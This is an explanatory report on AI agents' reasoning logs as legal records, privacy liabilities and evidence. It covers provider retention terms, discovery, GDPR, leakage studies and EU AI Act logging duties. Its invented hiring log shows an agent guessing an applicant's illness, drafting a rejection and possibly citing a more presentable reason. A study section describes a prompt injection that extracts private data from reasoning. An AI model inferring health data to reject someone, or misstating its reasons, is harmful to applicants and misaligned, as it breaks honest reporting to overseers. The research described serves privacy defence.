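# AI agents' reasoning logs as legal records, privacy liabilities and evidence in litigation

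## What is in an agent's reasoning log, and who holds a copy?

An AI agent is a system, built on a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as email, databases or code. A chatbot replies to a question directly, while an agent given the same question may search a mailbox, open several files, run a program and send a message before it answers. An agent log is the whole stored record of one such run. It can include the instructions, the documents the agent read, the notes it wrote while working out what to do, the commands it issued and the replies it got. Companies store much of this text to trace faults, detect misuse or let users resume a session, and sometimes only because the software saves it by default.

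Several bodies of law with competing requirements bear on these logs. Some statutes, including the EU's AI Act, require companies to record what certain automated systems do. Under data protection law, companies may keep only the personal data they need for a given purpose, and only for as long as they need it. A party to a lawsuit can demand documents relevant to the dispute, including ones that weren't written for outsiders. Courts and law firms have so far dealt mostly with the prompts people typed into chatbots and the answers they got, so applying the same rules to an agent's reasoning usually requires an argument by analogy, though often a strong one.

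### The layers of a log

Agent logs have no standard format, but most contain the same kinds of material. The system instructions come first. These are standing orders in which the organisation running the agent sets out the agent's role, limits and permitted tools. The user prompt is the particular request. A tool call is a structured command that the model writes, for instance to search a mailbox. The software around the model runs the command and returns the result to the model, which is how retrieved documents such as CVs and emails enter the log. Many agents also have a memory, made up of notes saved in one run and loaded in a later one. The final output is the answer or report that the user sees. The log also contains metadata, including times, the model's version, the account that started the run, safety scores, and counts of tokens, the word fragments by which model companies bill.

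The remaining layer is the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or an action. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, describes the model restating the question, trying approaches, checking intermediate results and abandoning paths that fail. Current models also reason between tool calls, so pieces of the trace appear throughout the log, each next to the action that followed it. Some Claude models also write short progress updates for the person watching the agent. With one of Anthropic's display settings, these updates arrive in the same kind of block as the reasoning, and a reader of the log cannot tell the two apart.

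### An invented example: the hiring agent

The log below is invented. A haulage firm uses an agent to screen applicants for a payroll job. One of them, Jana Novak, has sent a CV and exchanged two emails with the firm's recruiter.

| No. | Time | Layer | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | System instructions | Screen applicants for the payroll post against the published criteria. Ignore health, age and family status. Permitted actions: invite, reserve list, reject. |
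| 2 | 09:14:03 | User prompt | Assess application 0417 and take the next step. |
| 3 | 09:14:05 | Memory | Note from an earlier run: the payroll manager had two people on long leave last year and wants reliable cover. |
| 4 | 09:14:09 | Tool call and result | Open CV. Six years in payroll, two of them on the required software. No job between March 2024 and May 2025. |
| 5 | 09:14:15 | Tool call and result | Search mailbox. Two emails found. In one, Novak asks to move a phone call because of a hospital appointment. |
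| 6 | 09:14:21 | Reasoning trace | Fourteen-month gap, and now a hospital visit. Possibly a serious illness, maybe cancer treatment. Could mean absences, and the manager wants reliable cover. Leaning towards rejection. |
| 7 | 09:14:30 | Tool call and result | Save draft email: the firm will not be taking the application further. Draft saved. |
| 8 | 09:14:36 | Reasoning trace | The instructions rule out health. Drop the rejection. On experience alone: two years on the software, shortlisted candidates have four or more. Reserve list. |
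| 9 | 09:14:41 | Tool call and result | Delete draft. Set application 0417 to "reserve list". Both done. |
| 10 | 09:14:44 | Final output | Novak is on the reserve list. She has less experience with the required software than the shortlisted candidates. |

Nobody told the agent that Novak was ill. It guessed this from a gap in her CV and a polite request to move a call, and the guess appears only in entry 6. The recruiter reads entry 10 and sees only a sensible reason. In entry 8, the agent may have corrected itself, or the guess about her health may still have influenced the outcome, with software experience given as a more presentable reason. The log alone cannot settle this, because the answer depends on the trace's faithfulness, meaning how far it reflects what led the model to act.

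Without entries 6 and 8, the remaining record of actions and times resembles the audit logs that business software has produced for decades. An auditor with only this event log could establish that the agent opened a CV, searched a mailbox, saved a rejection, deleted it eleven seconds later and changed a status, but not why. The reasoning trace adds the agent's stated reasons, along with a medical guess and an abandoned plan. A human recruiter might have had the same passing thought but probably would not have written it down, so it would not appear in the firm's personnel files.

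That makes the trace unusually valuable but also awkward to own. Novak's lawyer would read entry 6 as evidence of motive, while the firm's lawyer would point to entry 8 as a safeguard that worked. The firm's data protection officer would see an applicant's health information, which the firm never asked for and has no obvious use for. The agent in the example need not have malfunctioned to record all this, though how often real traces pick up such details is an empirical question.

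### Raw, summarised and encrypted traces

The firm might never see entries 6 and 8 in the form printed above. A raw trace is the full text the model wrote. A summary is a shorter, readable version for customers and users. An encrypted trace is the full reasoning in a form only the model company (the company that runs the underlying model) can read. The company sends it to the customer, whose software returns it with the next request so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning.

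According to Anthropic's guide, as of November 2026, no display setting returns the raw reasoning trace. Customers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes and which Anthropic says preserves the key ideas. On the company's newer models the summary is off by default, so a customer who changes nothing gets a reasoning block with an empty text field. Either way, the response includes an encrypted version of the full reasoning in a field called the signature. Customers cannot reliably get the raw trace by prompting, because several recent Claude models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

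OpenAI does much the same. It does not expose raw reasoning, and it gives summaries only to customers who opt in. If OpenAI stores the exchange, the reasoning can stay on its servers, and the customer's software refers to it by an identifier. If OpenAI does not store the exchange, it sends the customer an encrypted copy by default. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series, describes an encrypted signature attached to every reasoning step and summaries that are off until the customer turns them on. Google charges for the full reasoning but outputs only the summary.

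So a customer of any of the three can store summaries and encrypted traces, but not the raw text. The blogger McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, looked for the model's reasoning in files that Anthropic's coding agent had saved to disk. McCanna found a 600-character signature and no text, and notes that Anthropic holds the key. An expert witness may also be unable to load a saved block into another account and have the model continue from it. Blocks from Anthropic's newest models work only in the account that produced them or a linked one, and OpenAI discards reasoning that comes from a different organisation or, on its latest models, reasoning that arrives after someone has edited the earlier conversation.

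By default, the hiring firm's log would show that the agent drafted and deleted a rejection, with a blank before and after. With summaries on, entry 6 might appear as a bland line about weighing a career gap against the need for cover, or it might mention illness, and the firm can't control which.

Most models and providers do return their reasoning, according to *Reasoning Tokens*, documentation from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to many firms' models. It names OpenAI's o-series as an exception. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* reports full access to the reasoning of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the raw trace, and may be the only party that has it.

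### Where the copies are

The model company is the first place to look for a copy. OpenAI distinguishes abuse-monitoring logs, which it uses to enforce its policies, from application state, which a feature needs to work. One request can create both. Anthropic's terms for business customers and developers differ. According to the June 2026 version of its business page, *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes developers' inputs and outputs within 30 days. According to its November 2026 developer page, *API and data retention*, it does not retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. It keeps prompts and outputs from those models, the Claude Fable and Mythos families, for at least 30 days. A customer's own contract would have to settle which page's terms apply. Google Cloud publishes its retention periods in *Google models not designated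 as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"*, a page on abuse monitoring.

| Copy | Default period | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | Legal duty, or protection of OpenAI's services or third parties |
| OpenAI responses, main developer interface | At least 30 days | Customer turns storage off |
| OpenAI stored conversations and hosted agents | Until the customer deletes them | |
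| Anthropic developer interface, most models | None, or up to 30 days (the pages differ) | Policy enforcement, legal duty |
| Anthropic Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days | Safety investigation, legal duty, special authorisation |
| Anthropic content flagged as a policy violation | Up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | |
| Anthropic hosted agents | Until the customer deletes them | Customer hosts the agent itself |
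| Google Cloud, most Gemini models | Up to 90 days, suspicious prompts only | Exempt by default under a negotiated master agreement |
| Google Cloud, leading Anthropic and OpenAI models | Up to 30 days, all prompts and responses | Exemption with the provider's approval |

These terms cover prompts, responses and outputs, but the companies set no separate periods for raw reasoning traces. It is reasonable to infer that "outputs" includes the trace, since all three companies charge for reasoning along with output, and Anthropic lists thinking among the features for which a customer can arrange to have nothing stored. Unlike a single request, a hosted agent relies on its earlier steps to continue, so its transcript tends to remain stored until someone deletes it.

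The deployer (the organisation that uses the agent) usually has the fullest readable copy, because its own software sends the instructions, receives the outputs and often runs the tools. In the example, the firm's mailbox system may keep the deleted draft for a while, and its recruitment database will show the status change whatever happens to the log. Google Cloud customers can also save requests and responses to their own database, though Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists that feature as off by default.

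Outside companies also receive copies. Many companies send records of running software to a monitoring vendor, which displays faults, delays and costs. Anthropic offers an export for this purpose and warns that once the vendor has the data, the vendor's retention and access rules apply. OpenAI gives a similar warning about MCP servers, the third-party services through which agents reach outside tools. If a firm buys its model through a cloud provider, that provider may also hold a copy. The documentation conflicts again on this point. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that retained data from Google's platform is stored in Google's cloud, while Google Cloud requires customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to enable sharing of that data with Anthropic.

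A copy of the log may also be on the user's own machine, which is easy to forget. McCanna found that Anthropic's Claude Code saves sessions to disk. Anthropic may hold a copy as well. An organisation can use Anthropic's Compliance API to retrieve transcripts of sessions that ran on users' machines, and Anthropic stores those transcripts for six years unless the organisation has set a different finite period. In *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking,'* a sponsored article, lawyers Cox and Dabdoub (2026) list personal devices, browser histories and exported PDFs among the places where companies forget to look.

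### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, a model company does not store prompts and outputs after processing them, with some exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents this as a clear promise to eligible customers, but customers need approval, and the exceptions are broad enough to matter, especially for agents.

OpenAI's zero data retention arrangement does not cover stored conversations, agents that OpenAI hosts, or images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material, which the company must report by law. OpenAI also reserves the right, with written notice, to withdraw particular models from the arrangement for particular customers. Anthropic excludes the agents it hosts, its consumer products and most of its chat interfaces. Even under the arrangement, Anthropic may keep flagged content for up to two years, and it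 retains the results of its safety classifiers, the automated filters that score each exchange. If a customer with zero data retention uses an ineligible feature, Anthropic does not block the request, but the arrangement does not cover that data.

To get zero retention on Google's platform, a customer has to turn off the features that retain data one at a time. The interface that stores conversation state does so by default. Google Maps lookups store prompts and outputs for 30 days, and Google's Deep Research agent stores session data for seven days. Customers cannot disable storage in either case. A customer's existing zero-retention approval from OpenAI does not cover OpenAI models bought through Google Cloud.

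The strongest models have made this arrangement harder to maintain. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30-day retention for Mythos-class models, though some organisations are exempt. The requirement exists because some attacks become visible only across many requests. Anthropic's example is an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets through. By default no Anthropic employee can read the retained text, and a tamper-proof log records all access. OpenAI responded in August 2026 with a preview of Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across requests while the content stays in storage, or under encryption keys, that the customer controls.

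Zero data retention binds only the model company, so it doesn't affect the deployer's database, the monitoring vendor's copy or the mailbox. OpenAI's version even adds to what the customer receives, because OpenAI sends the customer the encrypted reasoning when it isn't storing that reasoning itself. Where Private Safety Processing relies on customer-controlled storage, the customer also holds content that it might otherwise not have kept.

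### The legal terms

In retention law, a record is information that an organisation must or should keep because of what it documents, largely regardless of its medium. In *Preserving AI-Generated ESI in Anticipation of Litigation* (2026) ("ESI" means electronically stored information), the law firm K&L Gates advises companies using generative AI to set retention periods by a record's content rather than its format. It adds that companies may not need to keep exploratory prompts and drafts that do not inform a business decision. The advice concerns prompts, outputs and usage logs. If it is extended by analogy to the hiring agent, entry 6 could be argued either way. The agent abandoned the guess, which makes it look exploratory, but fifteen seconds later the agent decided what to do with Novak's application.

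In discovery, each side of a US lawsuit must hand over relevant material to the other. The duty covers documents in a party's possession, custody or control, so it can reach a log on a vendor's server if the party has the right to obtain it. Cox and Dabdoub say that opposing parties now routinely ask for prompts, outputs, settings and logs. Such a request would seem to cover a stored reasoning trace, although the two cases they discuss concern people's exchanges with chatbots. An encrypted trace raises another problem, because the deployer possesses it but cannot read it.

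A legal hold is an instruction to stop routine deletion because litigation is under way or reasonably expected. Losing evidence after that point may be spoliation, which a court can penalize. K&L Gates warns that telling employees not to delete anything may achieve little if the vendor's settings keep overwriting the data, and recommends that companies pause deletion or turn on logging in the tool itself. If Novak's lawyer first writes to the firm six weeks after the screening, it will normally be too late to save a copy that the model company keeps for only 30 days.

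Under European data protection law, chiefly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the controller decides why and how personal data are used, and the processor handles them on the controller's behalf. The haulage firm is the controller of Novak's data because it chose to screen applicants and to use an agent to do it. Its model supplier is ordinarily a processor. Anthropic says that it is the processor when customers use its own developer interface, and that the cloud provider is the processor when they use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or the version that Google manages. However, a processor that starts to decide on purposes of its own becomes a controller for that use. It is at least arguable that a model company does this when it keeps a customer's prompts for 30 days to enforce its own policies.

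## How much sensitive information do reasoning traces collect?

The guess about Jana Novak's health entered the hiring firm's log because the model wrote it down while working. Since 2025, researchers have measured how often models do this, usually by giving them invented personal data, setting them a task and searching the text they produce. Depending on the model and the test, they have found protected information in a few per cent to about 90% of traces, often when the final answer contained none.

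In these studies, a leak means that protected information appears in text where the test's rules forbid it, even if nobody outside the test reads it. A leakage rate therefore describes what a model wrote and does not measure harm.

### Copying, combination and guessing

A model can copy information into its reasoning trace from its instructions, documents or tool results. It can also combine several facts that reveal little separately into a sensitive conclusion, or guess beyond what the facts support. In entry 6 of the invented hiring log, the model copies the fourteen-month gap from the CV and the hospital visit from the mailbox, combines them into "possibly a serious illness", and then guesses "maybe cancer treatment".

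A copied fact also exists elsewhere in the firm's files, so the firm can search the log for its wording, but a search for phrases from Novak's CV would not find the conclusion about illness. Data protection law determines whether the firm must treat such an inference as health data.

### Copying, and the effect of longer reasoning

Copying is the easiest route to measure, because a researcher can plant a fact and look for it in the trace. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models in two ways, some with built-in reasoning and some without. In the probing test, each prompt contained one of 20 synthetic user profiles, a task such as booking a restaurant or a medical appointment, and a request for one of the profile's 26 fields, such as age or health conditions. The model was supposed to share the field only if the task called for it. Combining the profiles and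 fields with eight scenarios gave 4,160 prompts. In the agentic test, the models carried out tasks on simulated shopping, Reddit and GitLab sites, taking up to ten actions each.

For the probing test, the researchers told the models to use placeholders instead of real personal data while reasoning. Seven of the eight reasoning models used a placeholder in about 1% of traces or fewer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 5.4%. Real personal data appeared in 19% of traces for one model, 78% for another and roughly half for the other six. The researchers read 100 of the leaking traces and labelled about three-quarters of the leaks as plain recall of a single fact. For example, a model asked for the user's age would write it down before considering whether to share it.

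They also forced three of the models to reason for longer, by replacing the marker that ends the reasoning with words such as "Wait". As the reasoning grew from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the share of answers without an inappropriate disclosure rose by 9.85 percentage points on average. Two of the models also withheld more of the information that the task needed. But the share of traces with at least one private fact rose by 12.35 points, which someone checking only the answers would have missed. This part of the study used only three profiles and 640 prompts.

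In the agentic test, the reasoning models kept private data out of their actions in 84% to 95% of tasks. Their traces contained more private data than those of ordinary models told to think step by step, and were up to six times as long.

Text from the trace can also end up in the answer. The reasoning models in the probing test continued reasoning in the visible answer 5.55% of the time. Green and colleagues then tried a simple prompt injection, an instruction inserted into the input to make a model do something its operator did not intend. In 24.7% of cases on average, asking the model to repeat its reasoning revealed private data that a similar attack targeting its instructions did not.

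Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, included two closed models, Claude Opus and OpenAI's o3, among the six they tested. They placed one synthetic item in the prompt, asked the model for it, and counted a leak when the same item came back in the reasoning or the answer. Their eleven types of data fall into three risk groups:

- mild: name, sex, job title and employer
- medium: date of birth, phone number, email address and two kinds of network address
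- high: credit card and social security numbers

When asked directly for a sensitive item, the models leaked it in 52.3% of runs on average, compared with 86.3% when they were also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Llama 3.3 leaked a Social Security number in 4% of runs without the request for reasoning and in every run with it.

The prompt behind these figures described the scenario as fictional, asked for the data outright and told the model to set out its steps in its reply. The experiment shows that asking a model to write out its reasoning makes it more likely to repeat personal data. It is weaker evidence of how often an agent doing ordinary work copies such data into a separate trace.

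Ahrend and colleagues also varied the reasoning budget, the number of tokens a model can use for reasoning, from zero to 1,035. For most models, leakage jumped as soon as any reasoning was allowed and then levelled off. Only o3's leakage rose steadily, from almost nothing at 138 tokens to 53% at 1,035, which the researchers attributed to truncated replies at the smaller budgets. So the steady growth that Green and colleagues saw in their three models doesn't occur in every model.

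*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, November 2026) tested whether newer models do better. It gave open models the records of three invented people, in settings such as a hospital portal and a company's HR assistant, and instructed them not to tell the logged-in user about the other two. In 3% to 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, another person's data appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Google's Gemma 4 31B exposed records somewhere in its output in 3% of replies, while Olmo 3.1 32B Think did so in 50%, almost always in the reasoning. Adding an instruction not to repeat personal data while reasoning made no significant difference for any model.

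Most of those requests tried to extract someone's data, which makes copying more likely. But when Otroshi Shahreza asked questions unrelated to personal data, Olmo 3 7B Think still reproduced protected records from its context in up to 32% of replies.

Reasoning also does not always reduce leaks in the visible output. The Swiss model Apertus 8B leaked sensitive information in 79% of its answers with reasoning on, compared with 69% with it off. *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of conversations between agents, found that Qwen models leaked more with reasoning than without it, although results from one pair of small models showed that reasoning alone does not determine leakage.

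Training may help where instructions fail. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six small models to follow instructions about how to reason, such as using bullet points. The training examples contained nothing about privacy, but privacy scores rose by about 22 points on average in each of two tests. The models sometimes became less useful at the task.

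### Combining harmless facts

An agent with several tools can work out things that none of its sources contains. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that does this while preparing an expense report, with no attacker involved. It combines four pieces of information that are unremarkable on their own: a restaurant charge on a bank statement, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card listing the lunch guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It concludes that the user may be looking for a new job and includes this in the report to the user's manager.

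To test for this, the researchers wrote 1,000 synthetic tasks around planted conclusions. Each conclusion had to be sensitive, no single tool result could be enough to support it, and at least two results together had to be. The model chose from six tools by their descriptions, received saved results from the ones it picked, and wrote its answer. The researchers scored three things:

- The completion rate (CR) is the share of answers that do the job the user asked for.
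- The leakage rate (LR) is the share of answers that state or clearly imply the planted conclusion, which the job never requires.
- The H-score combines them as 2 × CR × (1 − LR) / (CR + (1 − LR)). This is a harmonic mean, so a model cannot make up for constant leaking by being helpful.

The four models that could be compared leaked in 89.4% of final answers with reasoning off and 81.4% with reasoning on. With reasoning on, they completed 97.9% of the tasks, but their average H-score was only 31.2 out of 100.

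The researchers then graded the traces by the same standard and found the planted conclusion in 82.4% of them. It appeared in both the trace and the answer in 2,855 of 4,000 pairs, only in the trace in 440, only in the answer in 402, and in neither in 303. In about one run in nine, therefore, a stored trace would have contained the conclusion even though the answer did not.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro showed the widest gap in that direction, with the sensitive conclusion in 90.4% of traces and 79.3% of answers. Gemini 3.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, with the conclusion in 67.7% of traces and 80.8% of answers. Google outputs only summaries of the model's reasoning, so the 67.7% probably describes those summaries. If so, about two-thirds of them still contained the sensitive conclusion, and a firm that stores only summaries should not assume they are harmless. The researchers left GPT-5.4 out of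 this comparison because they had no trace to grade.

Leakage also rose with the number of tool results a task needed, from 78.7% with two to 93.4% with five when reasoning was off. A privacy instruction reduced leakage more with reasoning on than off, but even the most effective wording left leakage in final answers at 69.8%.

The 82.4% figure is high partly because the researchers built every task to contain evidence for a sensitive conclusion and to require the agent to read all of it. The test shows that models given such evidence usually write the conclusion down, but the researchers say the results do not estimate how often this happens in real deployments. AI models graded the results, and a human check of a 30% sample agreed with their grades on completion and leakage 90.3% of the time.

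### Guessing

Language models are good at guessing personal attributes from ordinary text. Qiao and colleagues cite 2023 work by Robin Staab and others in which models inferred location, income and sex. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) reports that even fairly simple classifiers can detect sensitive traits from the word choice and tone of Reddit comments. *InferPriv* (2026) describes a test for assistants in which a second model sees only an outgoing message and makes up to three guesses about the writer. The second model is told to guess the private attribute behind a request, not to restate a practical detail such as being unavailable at a certain time. Novak's request to move a phone call is the kind of message such a test would use.

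That work shows what a model can guess, but not how often an agent writes a guess into its log unprompted. The three main leakage studies don't measure this either. In the probing test, Green and colleagues compared extracted data with the user's profile, so an invented illness would not have matched anything. Ahrend and colleagues counted only repeated strings, and Qiao and colleagues looked for conclusions that the evidence supported. A wrong guess about someone's health might be the most damaging line in the log, but all three studies could fail to count it as a leak.

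### Can filters catch the leaks?

A company could run a filter over the trace before anyone sees or stores it. Ahrend and colleagues compared five such filters. The score in the table below is a risk-weighted F1. F1 combines the share of leaks a filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers calculated F1 for each type of data and then averaged the results, weighting mild-risk types by 1, medium-risk types by 3 and high-risk types by 9.

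| Filter | Method | Leaks caught | Risk-weighted score | Best filter for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Patterns, such as an @ sign or a long number | 41% | 0.63 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Trained classifier | Word statistics learned from 2,220 examples | 32% | 0.31 | No model |
| GLiNER2 | Small model that labels names, numbers and similar items | 56% | 0.84 | o3, Claude Opus |
| o4-mini as judge | General model asked whether the text leaks | 49% | 0.68 | No model |
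| Claude Opus as judge | Same, with a stronger model | 85% | 0.74 | Llama 3.3, Mixtral, Qwen3 |

No filter did best on every model's output. Claude Opus caught the most leaks overall but missed some of the high-risk ones, which is why GLiNER2 has the better weighted score. Opus's results also varied widely, from 0.998 on Llama's output to 0.256 on DeepSeek-R1's, where simple rules did best. GLiNER2's lowest score was 0.619. A company that changes its model would therefore have to test its filter again.

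All of these scores concern data repeated word for word, and paraphrased data is harder to detect. For example, neither rules nor a list of Novak's personal details would flag "possibly a serious illness". *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) found that pattern matching and automatic recognition of names and identifiers together caught only 18% of the leaks in a labelled test set, because models mostly reworded what they disclosed. A model acting as judge caught 93%.

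Filtering during the run also makes answers less useful. When Green and colleagues replaced personal data in the trace with placeholders before the model wrote its answer, privacy improved by about 3 points on average and usefulness fell by about 8. Filtering only the stored copy, as part of a retention design, would avoid that loss because the agent would already have finished its work.

Deleting the trace may still leave sensitive information behind. When asked whether a person had a mental-health diagnosis in Otroshi Shahreza's test, Qwen3 32B declined to answer for 75% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those without one. An event log that recorded only refusals would therefore still give some indication of who had a diagnosis.

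### From test results to exposed logs

El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish three things that are often called a "leak". An agent may break a data minimisation policy by writing down more than its task needs. The surplus text raises the risk of a breach, since it can be stolen or kept too long. A breach happens only when someone unauthorised gets the data. Their benchmark measures policy violations and the conditions that create a risk of breach. In a sample of 100 scenarios per model, the logged reasoning of all five models contained protected data more than 60% of the time, while the final answers contained almost none. The models were older ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

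Recent reports of real data exposures concern chat logs, screenshots and prompts. They apply to reasoning traces only by analogy, though a stored agent log often includes all of these and may sit in the same storage. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the news site Cybernews found that the AI service 302.ai had exposed 17.6 million files in online storage. The files included more than 144,000 AI chat logs containing personal information. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that they also included business documents. Nobody has confirmed that an attacker took anything.

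A case from September is closer to agent logs. *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes AI agents that left screenshots containing companies' sensitive data in the open.

There is also evidence that outsiders have used information they found in prompts. The security firm Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026, each containing unique web addresses and decoy login credentials. Third parties opened the addresses and used the credentials, according to BagheeraAltered's (2026) newsletter summary, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*. Dragos reported signs of compromised providers and of marketplace companies reading customers' prompts without permission.

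## What logging does the EU AI Act require?

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, will soon require companies to keep logs for some AI agents, even though a company worried about exposure might prefer to store none. The requirement covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which are subject to its heaviest duties. The provider, which places the system on the market, must build it to record events automatically. The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control, normally for at least six months. These duties start on 2 December 2027 for new AI agents used in hiring. No article deals specifically with reasoning traces, so whether a log must contain them is a matter of interpretation.

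### Which agents are high-risk?

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product such as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which includes uses in education, credit, policing and employment. The employment entry covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, and the invented hiring agent does both.

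The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Classification depends on what a system is for, so the same agent could be high-risk when it screens job applicants but not when it books lorry repairs.

Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural task. An agent that only converted CVs to a common format might qualify, though its provider would still have to write down the reasons for claiming the exemption and register the system. The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, which means using automated means to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as performance at work. An agent that weighs Jana Novak's experience against that of other applicants is almost certainly profiling her.

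If the haulage firm bought recruitment software with the agent built in, the software vendor is the provider and the firm is only a deployer. If the firm instead wrote its own screening instructions for a general-purpose agent, Article 25 probably makes the firm the provider, with all of a provider's duties, because those instructions gave the agent a high-risk purpose.

An agent that only answers customers' questions about deliveries would normally fall outside the high-risk rules, so the Act's logging duties would not apply to it. Its provider may still have transparency duties under Article 50, such as making sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. The law firm COBALT points out that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, despite the delay to the high-risk rules. Article 50 does not require a log, although other laws may.

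### When the duties start

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Annex III systems. Six days earlier, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed the start date because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's summary describes the two main groups as stand-alone systems and systems embedded in products as safety components.

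| High-risk system | When logging duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in Annex III, such as hiring agents | From 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in Annex I products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI safety components in machinery | By 2 August 2028, through new rules under the Machinery Regulation |
| Systems already on the market at the relevant start date | Once their design changes significantly |
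| Existing systems meant for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 12, 13, 18, 19, 21 or 26, which contain the duties on logs and documentation, but it could still narrow some of those duties for AI in products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and in those cases it can limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25. Those articles include the provider's logging duties but not Article 26, so the deployer's duty to keep logs would remain.

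The rule for older systems may matter more for agents. It depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. A hiring agent launched in November 2027 would therefore stay outside the logging rules until its provider significantly changed the design. Companies often replace an agent's language model without changing the rest, and the Omnibus does not settle whether that is a significant change.

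### What the system must record

Article 12(1), as given on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. This is a design requirement, and it does not mean that individual log entries must be kept for the system's whole lifetime.

Under Article 12(2), the log must make the system's functioning traceable to a degree that suits its intended purpose. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a guide from a German technical association, sets out three uses that the recorded events must serve:

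- identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk, or may have undergone a substantial modification
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system in operation

Risk here includes risk to fundamental rights, such as discrimination by the hiring agent. A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose, such as giving a CV-reading agent access to the firm's mailbox. A provider could also compare logs from many customers and find that the agent tends to reject people with career gaps, a pattern that a single firm might miss.

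The Act does not say which fields a hiring agent's log must contain. Many guides suggest otherwise because they misread Article 12(3), which does contain a detailed list. For example, *Logging Obligation (Article 12 EU AI Act)*, an online compliance guide, presents an activation time, a reference database and the names of human reviewers as mandatory for high-risk AI in general. Those items come from Article 12(3), which applies only to remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. These systems must record at least:

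- the start and end of each use
- the database the system searched
- the input data that produced a match
- the people who verified the result

A provider of a hiring agent may choose to record similar details, and usually should record when each run began, but it has to decide for itself what to log based on the three uses above.

Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions for use that describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. For an agent built on a commercial model, useful instructions would explain that a blank reasoning block is normal and that any readable summary comes from a different model. Without that explanation, a recruiter could easily mistake a summary for the agent's own words.

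### How long providers and deployers must keep the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs "to the extent such logs are under their control". Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. If a software vendor hosts the hiring agent and sends the haulage firm a copy of each log, both must keep the logs they hold. Neither can count on the model company, which may keep its own copy for only 30 days. A zero data retention arrangement is compatible with these duties as long as the provider and deployer keep their own logs.

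If an agent's reasoning is encrypted, storing the unreadable block might satisfy a literal duty to keep it but would not let an inspector read what the agent wrote.

Six months is a minimum, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), would require providers to consider whether a foreseeable harm is irreversible. If it is, they would have to keep logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause. The draft counts interference with fundamental rights as harm, so a job lost to discrimination might qualify. Six months could be too short in that case, because an applicant can easily take longer to discover why a firm turned her down.

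Other laws can lengthen or shorten the retention period. Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, sets the six-month minimum "unless provided otherwise in the applicable Union or national law ...". Article 26(6) contains the same exception.

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period that could replace the AI Act's six months, only the general rule that organisations may keep personal data no longer than a purpose requires. One could argue that this rule does not "provide otherwise", and that complying with the AI Act is itself a purpose for keeping the log. The opposing argument is that the exception would have little effect if the GDPR's main rule on retention could never trigger it, and that Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves the GDPR intact. This second argument seems stronger for details that no one needs for the three uses in Article 12.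 A firm would have trouble using it to justify deleting the whole log after a week, since a record of times, tool calls and results is what the AI Act most clearly requires.

Banks and other financial institutions with internal governance duties under EU financial services law must keep these logs as part of the records that law requires. Keeping logs for longer may also be prudent because missing evidence can count against a company under the EU Product Liability Directive.

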